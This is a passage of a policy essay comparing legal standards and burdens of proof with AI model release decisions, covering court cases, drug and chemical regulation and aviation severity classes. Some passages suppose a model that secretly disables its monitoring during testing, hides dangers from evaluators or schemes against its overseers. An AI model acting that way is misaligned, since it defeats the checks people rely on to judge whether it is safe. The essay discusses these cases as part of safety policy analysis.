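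Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that Addington hadn't disputed his own history of assaults, yet Texas still had to meet the higher standard. He saw the same massive intrusion on liberty in both cases.

The majority's reasoning makes some sense under *Mathews*, since an extra safeguard is worth less where mistakes are rare. But it risks counting the same fact twice. If someone has committed a crime because of mental illness, it is more probable that they are dangerous. That already helps the government meet the standard of proof, so it isn't a reason to lower the standard as well. A developer might similarly argue for a weaker standard because its new model resembles one already in safe use. The resemblance should count as evidence of safety, but it shouldn't also reduce the amount of proof required.

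### When courts will depart from the ordinary standard

In January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* that an employer need only show by a preponderance of the evidence that a worker is exempt from overtime pay. Sales representatives for a food distributor said that the company owed them overtime, and the company replied that the law exempted them as outside salesmen. The lower courts had required the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

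The Supreme Court called preponderance of the evidence the default standard in civil cases and listed three main exceptions. Courts apply a higher standard if a statute calls for one or if the Constitution requires one, as in *Addington* and *Santosky*. They may also apply one in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking someone's citizenship.

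The sales representatives argued that overtime law serves the public's interest in a fair economy. The Court replied that laws against workplace discrimination also serve important public interests, but courts still apply the ordinary standard to them. Nor was it persuaded by the argument that employers control much of the evidence, although the state's control of the evidence had counted against New York in *Santosky*. This is probably because *Santosky* concerned what the Constitution requires before the state breaks up a family, while *E.M.D. Sales* concerned how to read a statute that didn't specify a standard.

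A legislature that wants the standard of proof for AI to rise with the severity of harm should therefore write that into the law. If a statute let an agency ask a judge to halt a model, as Anthropic's draft bill would, but didn't say how sure the judge must be, the judge would probably apply the preponderance standard whether the harm at stake was a $1 billion loss or possible extinction.

The higher standards in these cases also protect people from the government, whereas a standard for AI that rises with the severity of harm would protect the public from a developer's mistake. American courts offer a way to compare mistakes, but these cases don't establish that private companies must meet a higher standard whenever their products could do great harm.

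### How clear the verbal standards are

Harlan admitted that the names of the standards were vague. He quoted a remark by John Henry Wigmore, a leading authority on evidence law, that nobody had yet found a way to measure the strength of a person's belief. Still, the choice between two of those names made a difference to the boy in *Winship*.

One judge's ability to tell two standards apart doesn't show that jurors can reliably use all three. In *Addington*, the justices found no study of how juries apply the three standards. They guessed that people understand the difference between a preponderance and proof beyond reasonable doubt better than they understand the standard in between.

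The wording of that middle standard gives some reason to agree. The justices noted that "unequivocal," taken by itself, means proof that leaves no doubt, which is about as strict as the criminal standard, if not stricter. But courts had used "clear, unequivocal and convincing" as a version of the middle standard, and Addington's jury heard it too. A juror who took "unequivocal" literally could have held Texas to the criminal standard, though no one intended that.

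The word "preponderance" can also mislead. Harlan criticized the idea that it means weighing the amount of evidence on each side, because the judge is supposed to decide what probably happened. Someone reading an AI safety report could easily make this mistake, since two pages about a model that disabled its monitoring could matter more than 500 pages of passed tests.

Replacing the words with percentages would at least make disagreements easier to see. If one board member thinks "high confidence" means 80 percent and another thinks it means 99 percent, writing down a figure would reveal the difference before they vote. But a figure of 99 percent is only as reliable as the grounds for it.

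## The Briginshaw principle and why English courts gave up a sliding standard

Australian and English courts use only two standards of proof, the balance of probabilities in civil cases and proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. Neither country has a middle standard like the one the U.S. Supreme Court chose in *Addington*. But a civil case can depend on an accusation of fraud, child abuse or even murder, so judges had to decide whether the civil standard should rise with the gravity of the accusation. For more than fifty years some English judges wrote as though it did, until the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected this approach in 2008. Its reasons matter for AI because a safety standard that demands stronger proof for more severe harms would work in much the same way.

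### The Briginshaws' divorce

Frederick Briginshaw asked a court in Victoria for a divorce on the ground that his wife, Clarice, had committed adultery. The couple had separated in 1935, and Clarice later went to work in Tasmania, where she met a bank clerk at a dance. She and the clerk both swore that he had driven her back to her hotel, kissed her twice and gone no further. A friend of Briginshaw's sister had volunteered to collect evidence, and she swore that the clerk had admitted to her that he and Clarice had sex that night. Briginshaw and a private inquiry agent described other incriminating conversations but had nothing in writing.

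The trial judge read the evidence several times and found the case harder each time. All the witnesses had testified well, and he said, "I do not know what to believe." He added that if this were a civil case, he might well have thought that the probabilities favoured the husband, but he refused the divorce because he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt.

In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), the High Court of Australia held that a husband didn't have to prove adultery to the criminal standard, but four of the five judges still dismissed his appeal. Chief Justice Latham wanted a new trial because the trial judge had applied the wrong standard and never decided the case on the right one. Justice Dixon took the trial judge's remarks to mean that the judge had never actually believed the adultery took place, in which case the husband would lose on the civil standard too.

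Dixon's explanation became known as the Briginshaw principle. A civil court must be reasonably satisfied that something happened, and he thought that whether it could be satisfied depended on how serious the allegation was, how unlikely the event was and what would follow from the finding. Fairly thin evidence may be enough to settle which of two dates an agreed event happened on, but it wouldn't satisfy a sensible judge that somebody had done something gravely immoral. For serious allegations, Dixon ruled out "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". He denied that this amounted to a third standard between the civil and criminal ones.

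Some of his colleagues were less careful. Justice McTiernan wrote that divorce courts had adopted "a standard proportionate to the gravity of the issue", which sounds very much like a sliding standard. Justice Starke thought that a serious allegation remained unproved if the judge still had a reasonable doubt about it, which is hard to distinguish from the criminal standard.

Dixon also insisted that a judge must actually believe a fact to find it proved, and can't just mechanically compare probabilities. Lawyers still disagree about this. Before Lord Leggatt, a UK Supreme Court judge, gave his speech *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023), his audience voted on a hypothetical case in which a blue bus negligently runs someone down. The only evidence about who operated the bus is that the defendant runs 80 percent of the town's blue buses. About two thirds of voters thought this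 met the civil standard and one third thought it didn't, although 80 percent is well above 50. A developer who pointed out that four in five similar models had turned out to be safe would be offering the same kind of evidence, which is useful but doesn't come from examining the new model.

### Why the standard stays fixed in Australia

Later Australian law followed Dixon. In *Neat Holdings v Karajan Holdings* (1992), the High Court confirmed that the civil standard of proof is the same even when one side accuses the other of fraud. The court explained that judges ask for clear or cogent proof of fraud because people don't ordinarily commit it. Section 140 of the Evidence Act 1995 makes the balance of probabilities the civil standard and requires judges to take the gravity of the allegations into account when deciding whether a party has met it.

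The same standard of proof can require stronger evidence for a less likely claim. In an invented example, one disputed invoice in ten is wrong because of carelessness and one in a thousand because of fraud. The odds before considering the evidence are 1 to 9 for carelessness and 1 to 999 for fraud. We then multiply each by how many times likelier the evidence would be if that explanation were true than if it were false. To pass the 50 percent mark, that multiple must be more than 9 for carelessness and more than 999 for fraud.

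This explains why an unlikely allegation needs strong evidence, but not why the consequences of the finding should matter. A finding of fraud may end a manager's career, which makes a wrong finding worse but not necessarily more likely.

In *Perfectly Safe, Five Times Out of Six* (2019), a study of how Australian courts have used the principle, Harry Stratton argues that how unlikely an allegation is should determine how much evidence it takes to meet the standard, while how bad a mistake would be should determine the standard itself. Dixon's test combines both in one question, whether the judge is reasonably satisfied. The confusion affects many cases because *Briginshaw* is among the seven most cited decisions in Australian legal history, and parties rely on it in disputes over murder, fraud, discrimination and sexual misconduct.

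Stratton argues that judges wrongly assume serious allegations are unlikely, and that they worry too much about finding against an innocent defendant and too little about letting a guilty one off. Discrimination cases show why letting a guilty defendant off matters. An employee may have to prove what a manager was thinking, which only the manager really knows. If the judge wants unusually strong evidence because the accusation could ruin the manager, an employee who is telling the truth may lose for lack of that evidence.

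Stratton's title refers to Russian roulette. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers probably won't fire, so a court that asked only whether it was more likely than not to fire would have to treat it as safe. He would let the standard vary with the consequences of a mistake, though he accepts that current Australian authority rules this out. His objection is powerful when a court must decide what will happen, but weaker when it must decide whether a risk exists, because the court can be quite certain that there is a one-in-six chance of a bullet.

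### How the English standard began to slide

In 1950 the English Court of Appeal heard *Bater v Bater*, a divorce case about cruelty. Lord Justice Denning said that some civil allegations, such as fraud, needed a higher degree of probability than others, in keeping with the occasion. The decision was inconsistent. In a speech reprinted by the blog Stop Injustice Now (2008), Lord Hoffmann observed that the court held both that a judge shouldn't apply the criminal standard to cruelty and that a spouse had to prove cruelty beyond reasonable doubt.

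In *Hornal v Neuberger Products*, a 1956 misrepresentation case, the Court of Appeal was clearer. It applied the balance of probabilities, and Lord Justice Morris treated the gravity of the accusation as one of the circumstances a judge weighs in deciding where that balance lies. But later judges kept repeating Denning's phrase. In *Khawaja*, the government wanted to remove an immigrant it accused of entering the country by deception. Lord Scarman was reluctant to apply the criminal standard to a civil case, and said the choice between the two standards was largely a matter of words.

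*Re H* (1996) was supposed to clear this up. A girl said that her stepfather had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight, and the local authority wanted to protect her three younger sisters. The trial judge didn't find the allegations proved, but thought there was a real possibility they were true. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls said that the ordinary civil standard applied. He added that more serious allegations are less likely to be true, as fraud is usually less likely than negligence, and so need stronger evidence.

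Lord Nicholls said that he wasn't raising the standard, but many readers thought he had. Maclean and Hall, in *The standard of proof in children cases*, write that from 1996 people generally accepted that serious allegations in children's cases had to meet an enhanced standard. Both worked for Cafcass, which represents children in family courts. The misreading could leave a child in danger, because demanding stronger proof of the worst abuse made it harder for a court to protect a child from it.

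### One civil standard again

The House of Lords returned to the question in two cases in June 2008. In one, *In re B (Children)*, a 16-year-old girl had accused her stepfather of abuse, and the judge couldn't decide which of them was probably telling the truth. Lady Hale held that neither the seriousness of an allegation nor the seriousness of its consequences changes the standard of proof. She also rejected the assumption behind the cogency rule, saying there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability".

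In *Re S-B (Children)* (2009), the Supreme Court repeats an example that Lord Hoffmann gave. If one of two people must have assaulted a child, it makes no sense to start by reasoning that neither is likely to have done it because assaulting children is serious. Such assaults may be rare in general, but the general rate is the wrong starting point once we know that one of the two people committed one.

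He also sorted the confused cases into three groups. Some were civil in name only, such as applications for antisocial behaviour orders, and there the criminal standard was appropriate. In others, the judges were only saying that improbable events take better evidence to establish, which is a separate matter from the standard of proof. In the rest, the judges had mixed up these two questions. He concluded that outside the first group, the civil standard always means more likely than not.

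The other case, *In re CD* (2008), came from Northern Ireland. CD was serving a life sentence for murder and had been out on licence for less than a year when his 13-year-old niece accused him of sexual abuse. The government sent him back to prison. A panel of commissioners later found it more likely than not that he had abused her and her younger sister, and refused to release him. The Northern Irish Court of Appeal overturned the decision because the panel hadn't looked for especially cogent evidence.

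The House of Lords unanimously restored it. Lord Carswell called the standard "finite and unvarying", though some allegations need closer scrutiny than others. He borrowed Lord Hoffmann's illustration that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. In CD's case the medical evidence had already established that someone had abused both girls, and it was not inherently unlikely that a relative had done it.

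Lord Carswell also tried to give consequences a role. He argued that a bank manager is less likely to steal a small sum because he would be risking his whole career. That is reasonable if the manager expects to get caught, but it makes consequences only one more piece of evidence about what happened.

Lord Brown said more bluntly that if the evidence shows the manager was probably dishonest, a tribunal shouldn't find otherwise just to spare him the consequences. The consequences matter earlier, when somebody decides which standard should apply. Criminal convictions, for example, require proof beyond reasonable doubt because their consequences are grave.

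His distinction leaves much of the case for a graded bar intact. The Lords objected to judges adjusting one standard from case to case while calling it by the same name, but not to choosing a stricter standard for a whole class of decisions because mistakes there are worse. Requiring 95 percent confidence in one severity class and 99 percent in another would be consistent with Lord Brown's view, as long as someone wrote the figures down first. But if a rule required "sufficient" evidence from every developer and left reviewers to decide how much more a frightening model needed, it would bring back the confusion that followed *Bater*.

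### Proving the past and predicting the future

*Re S-B* concerned two brothers whom the court called Jason and William. When Jason was four weeks old, doctors found bruises on him that they thought someone had inflicted. The trial judge decided that one of his parents had done it, but could not decide which. According to the Supreme Court's summary of *S-B (Children)* (2009), she thought there was a 60 percent chance that it was the father and a 40 percent chance that it was the mother. William was born a year later, after the couple had separated, and the local authority took him from his mother soon after the birth. Nobody had ever harmed William, so the case for keeping him away depended on what might happen if he went home.

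The UK Supreme Court explained that a court must find it more likely than not that somebody hurt Jason, because that is a question about the past, but can act on a much smaller chance that somebody will hurt William, because that is a prediction. *Re H* had already established that a child is "likely" to suffer harm if there is a real possibility that can't sensibly be ignored, given the nature and gravity of the harm. The worse the harm, the smaller the chance that justifies acting, so a court may step in at a lower risk that a child will die than that a child will miss school. The judges do no arithmetic, but their rule follows the same logic as the formula L/(L + B).

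Most decisions about releasing an AI model depend on predictions of this kind. The developer may know that the model passed every test last month and still face a real possibility that it will help someone build a weapon next year. So the closest legal precedent for a graded bar is the rule about William's future, and *Briginshaw*, which is about proving the past, is a much poorer guide. The rule about William's future also answers Stratton's roulette problem, because nobody can sensibly ignore a one-in-six chance of death.

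The law's way of combining the two questions is harder to defend as a model for AI. English courts base predictions only on proven facts. Lord Hoffmann described the system as binary, with a fact in issue counting as 1 if the party with the burden of proof establishes it and 0 if not. A 40 percent chance that William's mother had bruised his brother therefore could not count against her, and the Supreme Court sent both boys' cases back for a new hearing.

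*In the matter of J (Children)* (2013) shows how far this rule can go. A three-week-old girl had died with multiple fractures, and an earlier judge couldn't establish whether her mother or her mother's partner had injured her. Years later, when the mother was living with a new husband and his children, the local authority's case rested only on the possibility that she had been responsible. The trial judge, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court all held that this wasn't enough. Lady Hale stressed that such cases are very rare, because the authority can usually prove other facts. She had argued in *Re B* that without the rule, families would have no protection from unsubstantiated suspicion.

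The rule survived *Re H* by three votes to two. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, argued that an air-raid warden who must prove that approaching aircraft are hostile before sounding the siren will usually sound it too late. Lord Hoffmann later conceded that this way of reasoning might be prudent for some predictions and that there was no conceptual objection to it. The Lords had rejected it only for decisions to remove children from their parents.

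AI testing looks more like the air raid. Suppose evaluators think there is a 40 percent chance that a model deliberately switched off its monitoring during a test, but the logs are incomplete and they can't settle it. If the model did, they put the chance of a serious incident after release at 5 percent, and if it didn't, at 0.1 percent. Weighing the two gives

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

A court that followed *Re H* would treat the sabotage as if it had never happened and put the risk at 0.1 percent. If the risk limit were 1 percent, the court would allow the release even though the full calculation puts the risk above that limit.

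Rounding a probable fact up to a certainty is just as dangerous. Leggatt describes a case in which a baby in hospital may have lost her oxygen supply. The mother might have turned off the tap on purpose, a student nurse might have turned it off by accident, or nobody might have touched it. To illustrate, the judge put the chance that someone turned it off at 55 percent and, if someone did, the chance that it was the nurse at 60 percent. A court that decided each question separately, treating each probable answer as certain, would find that the nurse did it. But 60 percent of 55 percent is only 33 percent, so she probably didn't. A developer can make the same mistake with a safety case. If the argument needs three independent claims to be true and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all three are true is only about 51 percent.

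Judges are wary of such figures. The Supreme Court thought the 60 and 40 percent in *Re S-B* were positively unhelpful once the judge had failed to identify who hurt Jason. Leggatt thinks percentages for past events usually give a false appearance of precision, because nothing measures how strongly testimony supports a belief. Yet he notes that courts regularly estimate future chances without statistics, for instance when they reduce a divorce award because the recipient might remarry. His warning also applies to the 40 percent in the monitoring example. It would be safer to give a range and check whether any figure within it would change the decision. Any figure above about 18 percent would put the model over the limit.

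### Whom the stricter standard protects

Civil courts usually treat wrongly finding for the claimant and wrongly finding for the defendant as equally bad, as Leggatt does in his example of a disputed debt. That assumption fails when releasing a dangerous model would be hundreds of times worse than holding back a safe one. The civil standard's long history is therefore a poor argument for applying it to AI.

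The cogency rule would be even worse. In *Briginshaw*, requiring stronger evidence for a grave accusation protected the wife, who stood to lose her marriage and reputation, whereas a graded bar for AI is meant to protect the public. If a regulator claimed that a model could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, a judge who followed Dixon might well ask for stronger evidence than usual, because the claim is grave, such attacks are rare and the company would lose a great deal. The regulator would then find it easier to stop a model that helps with petty fraud than one that helps with mass-casualty attacks, even though the official standard for both was 50 percent.

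Lady Hale's point offers some defence against this. Before anyone has tested the model, the rarity of such attacks is useful evidence. Once testers have watched it give a novice working instructions, that rarity is much weaker evidence of what the model could do, just as the general rate of child abuse gave the panel little information about CD. Her point applies equally to people who are worried about AI, who can't infer that a catastrophe is likely from how terrible it would be.

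The burden of proof is the hardest part to apply to AI. Lady Hale objected in *Re B* that if suspicion were enough, the accused parent would have to prove that the abuse never happened. Most proposals for a graded standard place a very similar burden on developers, who must prove that their systems are safe enough. The two cases differ partly because parents have a right to family life that the state needs strong reasons to override, while a company has no comparable right to release a model.

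CD's case comes closest to an AI release decision, because the commissioners had to weigh his liberty against the safety of the people he might hurt. The government had to prove the abuse, but Lord Brown thought CD couldn't complain about having to show that it was safe to release him, because he was already serving a mandatory life sentence for murder. The developer of a new model hasn't committed a crime, so there must be a different reason for placing the same burden on the developer.

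## Who has to prove what, and what happens when the evidence is missing

One possible reason is that the burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is weak, and evidence about the dangers of AI models is often weak.

### One trial under four rules

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with risky laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

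Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. A difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers also pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability that it helps at all.

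Suppose, for simplicity, that these results were about a single model awaiting release. The probability that it is dangerous depends on how much help we count as dangerous. If any help counts, the probability is 85.5 percent. If only help that at least doubles the success rate counts, it is about 13 percent, by a rough calculation from the published interval.

| Who must prove what | Any help is too much | Only a doubling is too much | Nobody ran the trial |
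|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must be over 50% sure of danger | No release | Release | Release |
| Regulator must be 95% sure of danger | Release | Release | Release |
| Developer must show safety is over 50% likely | No release | Release | No release |
| Developer must show safety is 95% likely | No release | No release | No release |

If the standard of proof is 50 percent, who bears the burden of proof makes no difference once the trial is over, because the model is either probably dangerous or probably safe. If the standard is 95 percent, the burden decides every case in which the chance of danger is between 5 and 95 percent. So a stricter standard makes the burden more important. If nobody has run the trial, the burden decides the outcome whatever the standard is.

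A legislature could reach nearly the same decisions as in the bottom row by letting the regulator block any model with at least a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. English courts do something similar when they protect a child from a harm that may never happen. But the regulator would still need evidence that the chance was at least 5 percent, and it would have none if nobody ran the trial.

The burden of proof also affects how good the trial is. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer would be happy with such a weak trial if the regulator had to prove danger, since the model would be approved on a result of "no significant difference". If the developer had to prove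 that its model doesn't double a novice's odds, it would need to pay for a larger trial.

Even a larger trial would go out of date. The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because models and the tools built around them keep improving.

### How drug makers carry the burden

American law makes a company prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, even though the company hasn't committed a crime. *Pfizer Inc. v. Richardson*, a federal appeals court decision, recounts that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 barred new drugs from interstate commerce until the maker's application had taken effect. Officials judged these applications mainly on safety. Congress added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Since then, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott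 & Dunning* (1973), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works.

The statute defines that phrase mostly by the kind of study required, although it sounds like a degree of certainty. The definition calls for adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The D.C. Circuit (1975) quoted it in *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a case about the FDA's refusal to approve a drug called Cothyrobal. The judges said the burden was on the drug's sponsor, but they set aside the refusal because they thought the company should have had a hearing. An AI developer that bears the burden of proof could reasonably ask for the same right.

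The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets the FDA refuse a drug if the company's studies don't include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. This standard rises as scientists invent better tests. It would suit AI, where a list of required tests could be out of date within months.

The company's burden of proof continues after approval. The 1938 Act originally let officials suspend a drug if later experience or new kinds of test showed that it was unsafe. The amended text, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), also lets them withdraw approval when new evidence shows that a drug "is not shown to be safe". Under this wording, the FDA has to prove only that the original case for the drug's safety no longer holds up, not that the drug hurts people. A similar rule for AI would allow a regulator to withdraw a model after someone found a way around its safeguards,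 without waiting for an attack.

Gathering evidence before approval takes time. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the approval pipeline, while AI models took only four to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A seven-year review would therefore approve models that nobody wanted any more. AI tests needn't take that long, but good ones still take time. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, and their paper came out about six months after the last session.

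### No data, no market

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, puts the burden of proof on companies in a quicker and looser way. It came into force in 2007, partly because the authorities had been responsible for assessing chemicals already on the market and had assessed very few. Its Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must register it and supply data on its hazards. Larger tonnages require more data, and from ten tonnes a company usually also has to write a safety assessment.

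The "no data, no market" rule for chemicals is less strict than it sounds. The European Chemicals Agency first checks that a company's registration is complete, without judging the quality of the data. If the agency raises no objection within three weeks, the company can normally go ahead. The agency later examines only some registrations in depth. For some of the most expensive studies, a company can register with a proposal to do the test and sell the chemical while it waits for the results.

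The burden of proof, like the standard, can depend on the hazard. Under REACH, companies need the European Commission's permission to use substances on a list of especially hazardous chemicals. To get it, they must show that they adequately control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. For other chemicals, the authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable before they impose a restriction.

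An AI rule like REACH would be fast enough to keep up with new models, but it could allow a model's release based on a report that nobody had read critically. Drug regulators avoid this by judging the studies before the first sale, which is one reason drug approval is slow.

### The case for putting the burden on AI developers

*Shifting the burden of proof*, a post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, proposed applying the drug model to AI. Developers would provide evidence of safety, and a government body, or one the government had approved, would review it. The post criticized the habit among some language model testers of assuming that a model was safe if an outside evaluation team couldn't find anything wrong with it.

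It gives several reasons. The worst outcome is the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity, while the gain from rushing is getting safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Tests may miss dangers, particularly if a model has learned to hide them. Developers also have more money, expertise and access to their models than outside auditors.

The size of the possible loss is a reason for a high standard of proof, but not for putting the burden on developers, since L/(L + B) is the same whoever brings the evidence. Developers' advantage in resources is a better reason to give them the burden, because they can produce the evidence most easily. If the decision goes against them when evidence is missing, they also have a reason to produce it.

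Critics of this approach argue that much past innovation might never have happened if every inventor had first had to prove that an invention was safe. Some supporters reply by dividing the burden. People who worry about a technology must first show that it could be dangerous in principle, and only then must each maker show that its own product is safe. This seems fair, and it spares makers of low-risk products such as spam filters from having to prove safety to a regulator. It also gives a reason to place a burden on developers who have done nothing wrong, once others have shown that the technology could be dangerous. Supporters think they have already shown this for frontier AI.

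*Affirmative safety* developed the idea into a fuller scheme in 2024, with a sample limit for each risk. The limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They have no stated time period, so a developer couldn't tell whether 1 in 100,000 applied to a year or to the whole life of a model.

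Developers could support their case with evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. They might also have to show that they have good security, a serious safety culture and plans for emergencies. In one suggested test, the developer receives models that give identical answers. The developer then has to examine their internals to find the ones that learned in training to disobey when nobody is paying attention.

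*Affirmative safety* acknowledged that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were scarce. A developer in 2024 would therefore have had to rely mainly on the model's behaviour, which a deceptive model could fake.

### Objections to the word "proof"

One reader of the LessWrong post agreed with it but preferred the term "burden of evidence", because he didn't expect companies to offer anything he would call proof. He expected a company to report that it had spent a certain amount on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and had found no problems.

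He is right about what testing yields, but the proposal doesn't depend on the word "proof". The post asked for evidence, and courts use "proof" to mean something well short of certainty. The harder problem is how much evidence would be enough. The post acknowledged that researchers had no concrete answer and suggested erring on the side of caution until they did. Another reader replied that the rule, taken literally, would ban AI development.

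That reader also worried that officials who didn't take it literally might demand a 6,000-page "proof" that only companies with compliance departments could write. Or they might make developers prove something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur, which would have little to do with catastrophic risk. The completeness check in REACH suggests the worry about paperwork is reasonable.

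*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's framework, which says AI systems should be deployed only if their safeguards "have proven effective". The framework scored 10 percent for proof that its planned safeguards would be sufficient, because it offered none. It scored zero for outside verification, which it never mentioned. The LessWrong proposal would have added a government review before release, although that wouldn't help much if the reviewer checked only the length of the documents.

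A subtler objection is that checking a model for deception may be harder than avoiding creating a deceptive model, because the checker has to outwit a capable system that is trying not to get caught. If regulators settled on one type of behavioural test, companies might work on passing it and neglect better ways of training models. The proposer replied that regulators should be flexible and accept evidence about training as well. That is sensible, but it gives the regulator more discretion and makes it harder for a developer to know in advance what evidence will be enough.

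### Careful developers and their competitors

Strict rules could also stop a careful company and let a reckless one reach the most powerful AI first. Supporters of a reversed burden want it to bind every company, which answers the objection within one country. *Affirmative safety* criticises the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology partly because companies are free to ignore it. But a national rule wouldn't bind foreign competitors, which governments also care about. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), President Trump delayed his order because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, kept the review voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement.

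People who accept a reversed burden of proof disagree about which regulator to copy. Some prefer aviation regulators, because the FDA has a reputation for keeping good medicines from patients. Others reply that AI regulators will face the same dilemma as the FDA. An overcautious aviation regulator mostly costs airlines and passengers money, whereas delaying a drug's approval can lead to deaths, and so might delaying the release of an AI system that speeds up medical research.

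### Where recent proposals put the burden

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that attention has been shifting towards showing that a frontier system is safe enough to deploy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said on a podcast that AI companies should have to convince a regulator of this before release, as drug companies do with "about $1 billion worth of work" (reported in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

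Amodei's position is less clear. He proposes to treat frontier models like aircraft and block their release "if they do not meet high standards of safety", so the developer would have to show that its model is safe. But his detailed list would let the government block a model if it is found to present unacceptable risks, which puts the burden of proof on the government. His company's draft bill is closer to the list, since the government would have to persuade a judge before halting a model. If a trial as inconclusive as Hong and colleagues' were the only evidence, the model would probably stay on the market.

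OpenAI has called for a mandatory rule that a government centre test the most powerful models before release, as The Decoder reports in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. This would make it much less likely that a model is released untested. It wouldn't settle what to do when a result is unclear, because models would have to be tested but wouldn't necessarily have to pass.

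Even when a developer makes a safety case, the burden of proof can end up with its customers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that its model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. The argument covered only Google's internal use and relied partly on Google's oversight. A business that buys access to the model doesn't get that oversight, so it has to design its own controls and show that they work, usually while knowing less about the model than Google does.

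The proposed remedy is for developers to supply each model with a safety justification that customers can build on, as makers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already do. REACH deals with a similar problem by having suppliers describe the conditions for safe use. A customer that wants to use a hazardous chemical outside those conditions generally has to make its own safety assessment.

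## Sorting the hazards of general-purpose AI into severity classes

Under a graded standard, how strongly a developer must prove its model safe depends on how much harm the model could do, so someone has to assign each possible harm to a severity class. Aircraft makers have done this for decades, but they have the advantage of knowing what each part of an aircraft is for.

### Classes for aircraft systems

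The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Early in the design, the manufacturer lists what each system does and works out how the aircraft, the crew and everyone else would be affected if it stopped working or malfunctioned. The manufacturer then assigns each failure to one of five severity classes. Every class except the mildest has a limit on how often such a failure may happen.

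| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
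| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A fault that could make every cockpit display show the wrong altitude is catastrophic, because pilots flying in cloud might descend into a hillside. If the fault affects only one display and the pilots can check the others, it may be only major, and the permitted probability is 10,000 times higher. The class depends on what the fault would do, not on how likely it is. The manufacturer then has to prove that the fault is unlikely enough for its class.

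The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities reckoned that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted no more than one such accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 and gave each an equal share:

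10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures and each just met the limit, the total would be ten times what the authorities intended. The FAA treats the limit as a guideline, and a manufacturer that meets it can still fail to show compliance if experience suggests that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

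### What the car industry adds

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, considers exposure and controllability as well as severity. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* describes exposure as how much of the time the hazard could arise, and controllability as how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury. For example, exposure for a headlight failure depends on how much people drive in the dark. The three ratings together give either an assurance level from A to D, with D the strictest, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough.

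Exposure is the probability of being in a given driving situation, not the probability that the part will fail. An engineer can find out how often people drive at night without knowing how often headlights fail. Slides from the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center list this separation of risk level from failure rate as a strength of the standard.

The ratings still take a lot of judgement. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* had to infer from the standard's examples that each step in exposure is roughly a factor of ten, with one class below 1 percent of operating time and the next from 1 to 10 percent. It predicted that new guidance would narrow engineers' assumptions but not remove them. That guidance, SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015), covers only collision hazards in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. If rating cars consistently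 requires guidance that narrow, we shouldn't expect consistent ratings for a model that can do almost anything with text and code.

### Why general-purpose models don't fit

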